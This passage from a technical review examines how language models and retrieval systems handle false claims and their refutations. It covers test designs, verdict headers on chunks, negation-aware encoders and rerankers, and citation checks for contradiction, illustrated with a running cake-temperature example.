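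Metadata can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules, so that the researchers could check how well a model inferred a text's hidden source. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the source from short prompts, and they did better on the study's tasks only when the prompt was long enough to reveal it. Most questions to a chatbot are short, so a model that had learned to rely on labels might be less able to detect that an unlabelled text in its prompt came from a dubious source.

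These papers measure how efficiently models learn and how well they perform afterwards, so they don't show whether a model learns less from a document marked as false. If false documents appeared without their notices in the final stage, which has no labels, the model would train on them as plain assertions near the end of its training. Tice and colleagues found that harmful material could have more lasting effects at that point. A developer who used this schedule would therefore have to leave those documents out of the final stage. With only true text, that stage would work like the unlabelled recipes in the toy model and make the false answer even less likely.

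### How to test a fix

A useful test has to distinguish a model that has learned to handle refutations from one that has learned less overall or rejects whatever it reads. It could start with several hundred false claims, from the absurd to the plausible, each with a true counterpart. Researchers would exclude a random half of the claims from training, then train five copies of one model on equal amounts of text about the other half.

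| Copy | Training text about the claims | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | What the model would answer anyway |
| Assertion | Documents that assert the false claims | How strongly the claims can take hold |
| Refutation | Real fact-checks of the claims | How large the problem is |
| Fix | The same fact-checks with labels, masks or rewriting | Whether the fix helps |
| Truthful | Matching documents with the true counterparts | Which changes come from further training in general |

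The main questions should contain neither the label nor the claim. "How hot should the oven be for a cake?" is suitable, while "Is it true that cakes bake at 450°F?" tests in-context reading and belongs in a separate score. If N, A and F are the rates of false answers from the neutral, assertion and fix copies, then

leak = (F − N) / (A − N)

is the share of the damage that gets past the fix. In the toy model, the neutral rate is 2%, plain assertions bring it to 90% and labelled ones to 29%, so the leak is 27/88, or about 31%. Adding an equal number of unlabelled true documents lowers it to about 14%.

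The held-out claims show whether a fix teaches a general skill. They need to include as many true statements as false ones, in the same style, because Raza and colleagues' results don't show whether the model judges claims better or just rejects more of them. If the fix raises the model's rejection rate by 30 percentage points on false statements and 25 on true ones, the model is hardly better at telling them apart.

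Researchers should also check that the model still learns true statements. They could put some new facts about invented towns or companies in ordinary documents and others under the label used for the false claims, then test the model on both. If the model learned fewer facts from the ordinary documents than it did without the fix, the fix would only have slowed training, as a lower learning rate might. If it learned fewer facts only from the labelled documents, the result would match what Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with their tag for unreliable text, and the developer would have to decide whether the loss was acceptable.

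The number of documents per claim also needs to vary. With 40,000, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a fix that partly works can look useless. Running the test with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents would show a partial benefit. The smaller numbers would also be closer to the number of fact-checks that a real rumour attracts.

Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city game showed why direct answers are not enough. The researchers should record the probability of the false answer as well as the model's first choice, and include tasks in which the claim matters only indirectly, such as programming the smart oven. They should also look for the story around a false figure as well as the figure itself. The truthful copy is essential here because further training on almost anything can change how a model performs on such tasks.

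Another question, "What temperature does the tip on baking forums recommend?", tests for a side effect of the fix. The model should answer 450°F and note that the tip is wrong. If it answers 350°F or doesn't recognize the tip, the fix has prevented the false belief by removing the information that other people hold it.

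## Fixes in retrieval and answering

Developers who can't retrain a language model can still change the text it receives and check its output. They can first intervene when the system splits and stores its documents, and information lost at that stage is hard to recover later.

### Chunks that carry the verdict

When a system splits a debunking article, the verdict usually ends up in the last chunk. The system can keep the verdict with the claim by giving every chunk a short header that states the claim, who made it, the article's verdict and the date. The table shows two chunks of the cake article before and after adding the headers, which are in bold.

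| Chunk | Stored without a header | Stored with a header |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A tip on baking forums holds that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. Its supporters promise a dark crust. | **Fact-check, 12 March 2026. Claim: cakes are normally baked at 450°F. Made by: users of baking forums. Verdict: false; the usual setting is 350°F.** A tip on baking forums holds that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. Its supporters promise a dark crust. |
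| Closing | Verdict: false. The usual setting is 350°F. | **(The same header.)** Verdict: false. The usual setting is 350°F. |

The closing chunk benefits too, because "Verdict: false" means little to a model that can't see which claim it refers to.

The header adds about 40 tokens to a chunk of 100, and it can distort the search. With the BM25 settings used earlier, a query word that appears once in the text and once in the header counts for about a quarter more than it would without the header. Chunks that never mentioned the claim now match it too, so one article could fill the results. The system can limit the number of chunks per article, or keep the header out of the searchable text and add it only when a chunk goes into the prompt.

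For professional fact-checks, the header can come from ClaimReview, a format that publishers embed in a page's code. It has separate fields for the claim, its source and the rating, so software can copy the verdict without interpreting the article. For pages without this markup, a language model has to read the whole document and write the header, and a misreading would appear on every chunk. An article that checks several claims needs a verdict for each, or the verdict on one claim may be attached to another. If a journal retracts a paper after the system has stored it, the headers on its chunks will be out of date until someone updates them.

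None of the studies described so far measured how often such headers, or ClaimReview data, prevent a wrong answer. Gracia's test with legal corrections, which comes closest, suggests that a model will use an accurate header, but it doesn't show how accurate automatically written headers would be.

### Training an encoder on claims and denials

Headers don't help a dense retriever whose vectors for a claim and its denial are nearly the same. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, addressed this by further training MPNet, a common text encoder, on sets of three sentences. Each set has a plain statement, a hedged version ("a yellow and black plane is reportedly flying") and a negated one. Training moves the statement's vector towards the hedged version and away from the negated one. With a single negated sentence, the loss is

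L = −log [ e^s(a, h) / (e^s(a, h) + e^s(a, n)) ]

where s is cosine similarity, *a* is the statement, *h* the hedged version and *n* the negated one. If the similarities are 0.80 for the hedged version and 0.95 for the negated one, the loss is 0.77. Lowering the second to 0.40 reduces the loss to 0.51. All three sentences share a topic, so the encoder can't do well just by recognising topics.

Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 50,000 sentences. The negated versions used "not", words like "no" and "never", negative prefixes, or opposites, such as "grounded" for "flying". The researchers then discarded versions that differed too much from the original. In one discarded pair, the original sentence said that the Red Cross had reported 400 dead but Mexican officials disputed it. GPT-3.5 negated this as "400 were not dead", treating a reported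 claim as an asserted one. The remaining data formed 248,000 sets of three sentences.

The table compares the result, HedgeMPNet, with the original MPNet and two encoders that other researchers trained on less varied negation. The search and overall scores come from MTEB, a broad collection of tests for encoders.

| Test | MPNet | Jina | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance is 25%) | 8.1% | 14.6% | 18.1% | 40.6% |
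| ExcluIR (chance is 50%) | 69.3% | 57.4% | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary search | 43.1 | 44.8 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general tests | 58.8 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

HedgeMPNet's score for ordinary search, which is what a retriever is for, fell by about a sixth. Truong and colleagues still describe it as competitive on general tests, where its average fell by less than two points.

The negated sentences seem to cause most of this loss. On a smaller set of search tests, training on the negation data alone lowered the score from 48.5 to 30.9. Training on the hedging data alone left the score nearly unchanged at 48.8, but raised the NevIR score only to 9.8%.

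The hedged sentences create a problem for debunking because training moves them closer to the plain assertion, even when a word like "reportedly" shows that the claim is someone else's. The list of hedging words given to GPT-3.5 also includes "doubtful", "questionable" and "wrong", which a fact-checker might use to reject a claim. An encoder trained this way may detect "not" well but treat "it is doubtful that" as near agreement.

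Separating claims from denials can also hide a rebuttal from the person who needs it. In one of Truong and colleagues' examples, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. This helps a user who wants pages that agree with the query, but someone who searches for the hoax claim would find the page that rejects it further down the list. A full debunking article repeats the claim, so it may fall less than a single sentence does. The system could search for both the claim and its denial, though with an ordinary encoder the two searches would return much the same pages.

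A lighter method leaves the encoder unchanged. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes an early version of a semantic adapter, which weights some dimensions of the vectors more than others. Suppose a claim's vector is (3, 1) and its denial's is (3, −1), where the first number represents the topic and the second whether the sentence denies the claim. Their cosine similarity is 0.80. Doubling the second number in both vectors lowers it to 0.38. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and none represents negation alone, so the weights are harder to find.

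The adapter improved results on tests of negation but lowered scores on ordinary sentence similarity by about one point. Those tests compare sentences and don't involve search, so they don't show whether the adapter avoids HedgeMPNet's loss.

### Changing the order of the results

Many systems combine word-based and dense search, which helps when one method misses a passage. A common way to merge the two lists is to score each passage 1/(60 + rank) in each list and add the scores. If BM25 ranks the cake claim first and its denial second, and the dense retriever does the opposite, each gets 1/61 + 1/62 and they tie. The formula brings both passages into the results without comparing what they assert. Abrishamchian and colleagues tested BM25 and dense retrievers only separately, so their results don't show how a combined search would perform.

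A reranker can make that comparison, and developers can train one on pairs that differ in negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained both a reranker and an encoder on NevIR and measured how this affected their performance on MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries. Training produces several versions of each model, so they compared two ways of choosing which one to keep.

| Model | Version kept | NevIR pairs correct | MS MARCO, mean reciprocal rank |
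|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (multi-qa-mpnet) | Best on NevIR | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Encoder (multi-qa-mpnet) | Best average of both | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| Reranker (MonoT5-base) | Best on NevIR | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| Reranker (MonoT5-base) | Best average of both | 71.6% | 0.30 |

Before this training, the encoder scored 11.1% on NevIR and the reranker 34.9%. Keeping the version with the best average preserved nearly all of the gain and much more of the ordinary search quality, but it required running a second test during training.

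The encoder trained on NevIR became worse at matching exact terms and ranked pages about other well-known people above the right page. A likely reason is that both passages in a NevIR pair are about the right subject, so this training never rewards the encoder for matching the subject to the query.

More varied data and less training may reduce the damage. Petcu and colleagues trained the same encoder on 2,114 examples written by GPT-4o mini that covered many kinds of negation. It scored 34% on NevIR and 0.33 on MS MARCO after one pass through the data, and 40% and 0.03 after 20 passes. Most of the improvement on NevIR therefore came in the first pass, before most of the damage to the MS MARCO score. The examples were rough. People who tried the ranking task on a sample got only about two thirds of the pairs right.

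Mistral 7B, a general language model used as a reranker, kept its ordinary ranking ability better than the encoder did. Petcu and colleagues found that after 20 training passes through NevIR, it scored 78% on that test and 0.60 on MS MARCO, where it had scored 0.53 after one pass. In van den Elsen and colleagues' version of the MS MARCO test, Mistral only had to reorder the top 30 results from BM25, and they counted only the 87 queries whose top 30 included a relevant page, so Mistral's scores there can't be compared with the encoder's.

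Giving a reranker examples in its prompt takes less work than training it. With five examples, GPT-4o's NevIR score rose from 70% to 77%, but Mistral's fell from 46% to 39%. What the reranker is asked to do may matter more than the examples. Llama 3 8B scored 74% when Truong and colleagues showed it two passages and asked which was more relevant. In van den Elsen and colleagues' test, a Llama 3.1 model of similar size scored 30% when asked to return a ranked list. The models are not identical, but the gap is large. Comparing passages two at a time requires many comparisons, though, since ten results make 45 pairs.

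### Labelling what each passage does with the claim

Even a perfect ranking doesn't indicate whether a page supports the claim, so a separate classifier could label each passage as supporting the claim, denying it or only reporting it. It would label a recipe that recommends 450°F as supporting, the full debunking article as denying, and the article's opening chunk as only reporting. The system could then present the denial as a denial instead of counting every page that mentions 450°F as support for the claim.

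TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, tested part of this idea in 2025. Its biomedical track asked systems to find up to three supporting and three contradicting research abstracts for each sentence of an answer. Sahoo and colleagues report that an automatic judge gave the best entry they list 53.4 out of 100 for finding support and 15.7 for finding contradictions.

One reason is that real contradictions are rare. Sahoo and colleagues' own system searched 1,000 abstracts per sentence and kept the first three that its classifier judged contradictory. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the abstracts, it would produce about ten false alarms, enough to fill all three places before it reached a real contradiction. Labelling the ten passages about to enter a prompt should be easier, because there are far fewer chances for a false alarm.

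Mizzaro, Della Mea and Roitero describe another entry, from the University of Udine, which combined word-based and dense search with a reranker and an inference model to look for support and contradiction. In a related task where systems wrote whole answers, human assessors accepted 29 of 30 answers from a Udine version labelled "sparse" (word-based) and 28 of 30 from one labelled "dense". The search method made little difference there, but the assessors judged the answers overall, not how they handled denials.

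The choice of labels also affects how a system handles reported claims. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, has a language model choose between support, contradiction and "not enough information". Its prompt includes a warning that evidence which doesn't mention a claim does not contradict it. Under these labels, the opening chunk of the cake article would be marked "not enough information", as would a passage about cake tins. A separate label for reported claims would be more useful, because the system could use it as a signal to fetch the rest of the article and look for a verdict. In the studies of news and moderation, models often confused a writer's own claims with those of a source, so this label would probably be the hardest to assign.

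### Asking who makes the claim

Even when the right text reaches the model, the model can still drop the attribution. A prompt can instruct the model to identify, before it answers, who makes the claim in each passage and whether the writer accepts it. For the cake article, the answers are "users of baking forums" and "no". The model could then write, "Cakes are normally baked at 350°F. A tip on baking forums recommends 450°F, but a fact-check found it false." If the prompt contains only the opening chunk without its header, the second answer should be "unclear", so the instructions must allow that answer.

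Asking such questions about retrieved articles makes each answer slower and more expensive. Gligorić and colleagues reduced wrongful flags in moderation with similar instructions, but that doesn't show how well the questions would work on retrieved articles.

Sahoo and colleagues told GPT-4o to state conflicts between sources in the form "While [1] reports X, [2] finds Y". This wording suits two studies that disagree, but it would present a forum rumour and the fact-check that rebuts it as equally credible. The instruction's effect is unclear because the researchers didn't test it separately. They also ran out of time to add their search for contradictions to this part of the system, so the model may have seen few conflicts.

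Their prompt also required a citation for every sentence and included an example answer. In their own tests, the share of sentences with a citation rose from 51% to 100%, but they had also changed how the system selected evidence.

One example shows a possible drawback of demanding citations. Asked "Why are genetically modified foods bad?", an earlier version opened with an uncited statement that scientific evidence did not support the claim that they are inherently bad. The final version opened with two citations and a description of the foods as a product of biotechnology designed to improve crops. Sahoo and colleagues preferred the second opening as grounded and neutral, but only the first addresses the question's assumption that these foods are bad. A prompt that demands citations could also tell the model to put the verdict first.

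### Citation checks that test for contradiction

Some citation checks measure only how well a page supports a sentence. *MCiteBench* (2025), a test of answers with citations, scores support from 0 (none) to 2 (full). On this scale, a debunking article cited for "Cakes are normally baked at 450°F" should get 0, the same as a page about gardening. These two errors need different fixes. If the page is unrelated, the system should look for a better citation, but if the page contradicts the sentence, the answer itself may be wrong.

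*SciArena* (2025), a platform for evaluating answers about scientific literature, labels each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. A system can also check its sources before showing the user an answer. NIST (2025), the US agency that organises TREC, describes an entry in which one model wrote the answer and another checked up to 30 retrieved abstracts for support or contradiction before the system cited any.

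Across 50 entries at TREC, an automatic judge found that on average 82.7% of citations supported the text and only 1.6% contradicted it. At that rate, a check that caught 90% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 5% of the other citations would flag about 64 of every 1,000 citations, of which about 15 would be contradictions. Someone would have to review the flagged citations, or the system would discard many good ones.

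Passing such a check doesn't make an answer good. The judge found no contradicting citations in Sahoo and colleagues' entry and 3.6% in the organisers' baseline, but human assessors accepted 26 of the baseline's 30 answers and 24 of Sahoo and colleagues'.

The check also needs enough of the page to include the verdict. The full cake article has about eight times as many tokens as its opening chunk, while a header stating the verdict adds about 40 tokens to the chunk. The check should keep the attribution in the answer it is testing. The article supports "A tip on baking forums recommends 450°F" and contradicts "Cakes are normally baked at 450°F", but a checker that compares only the temperatures would treat both sentences alike.
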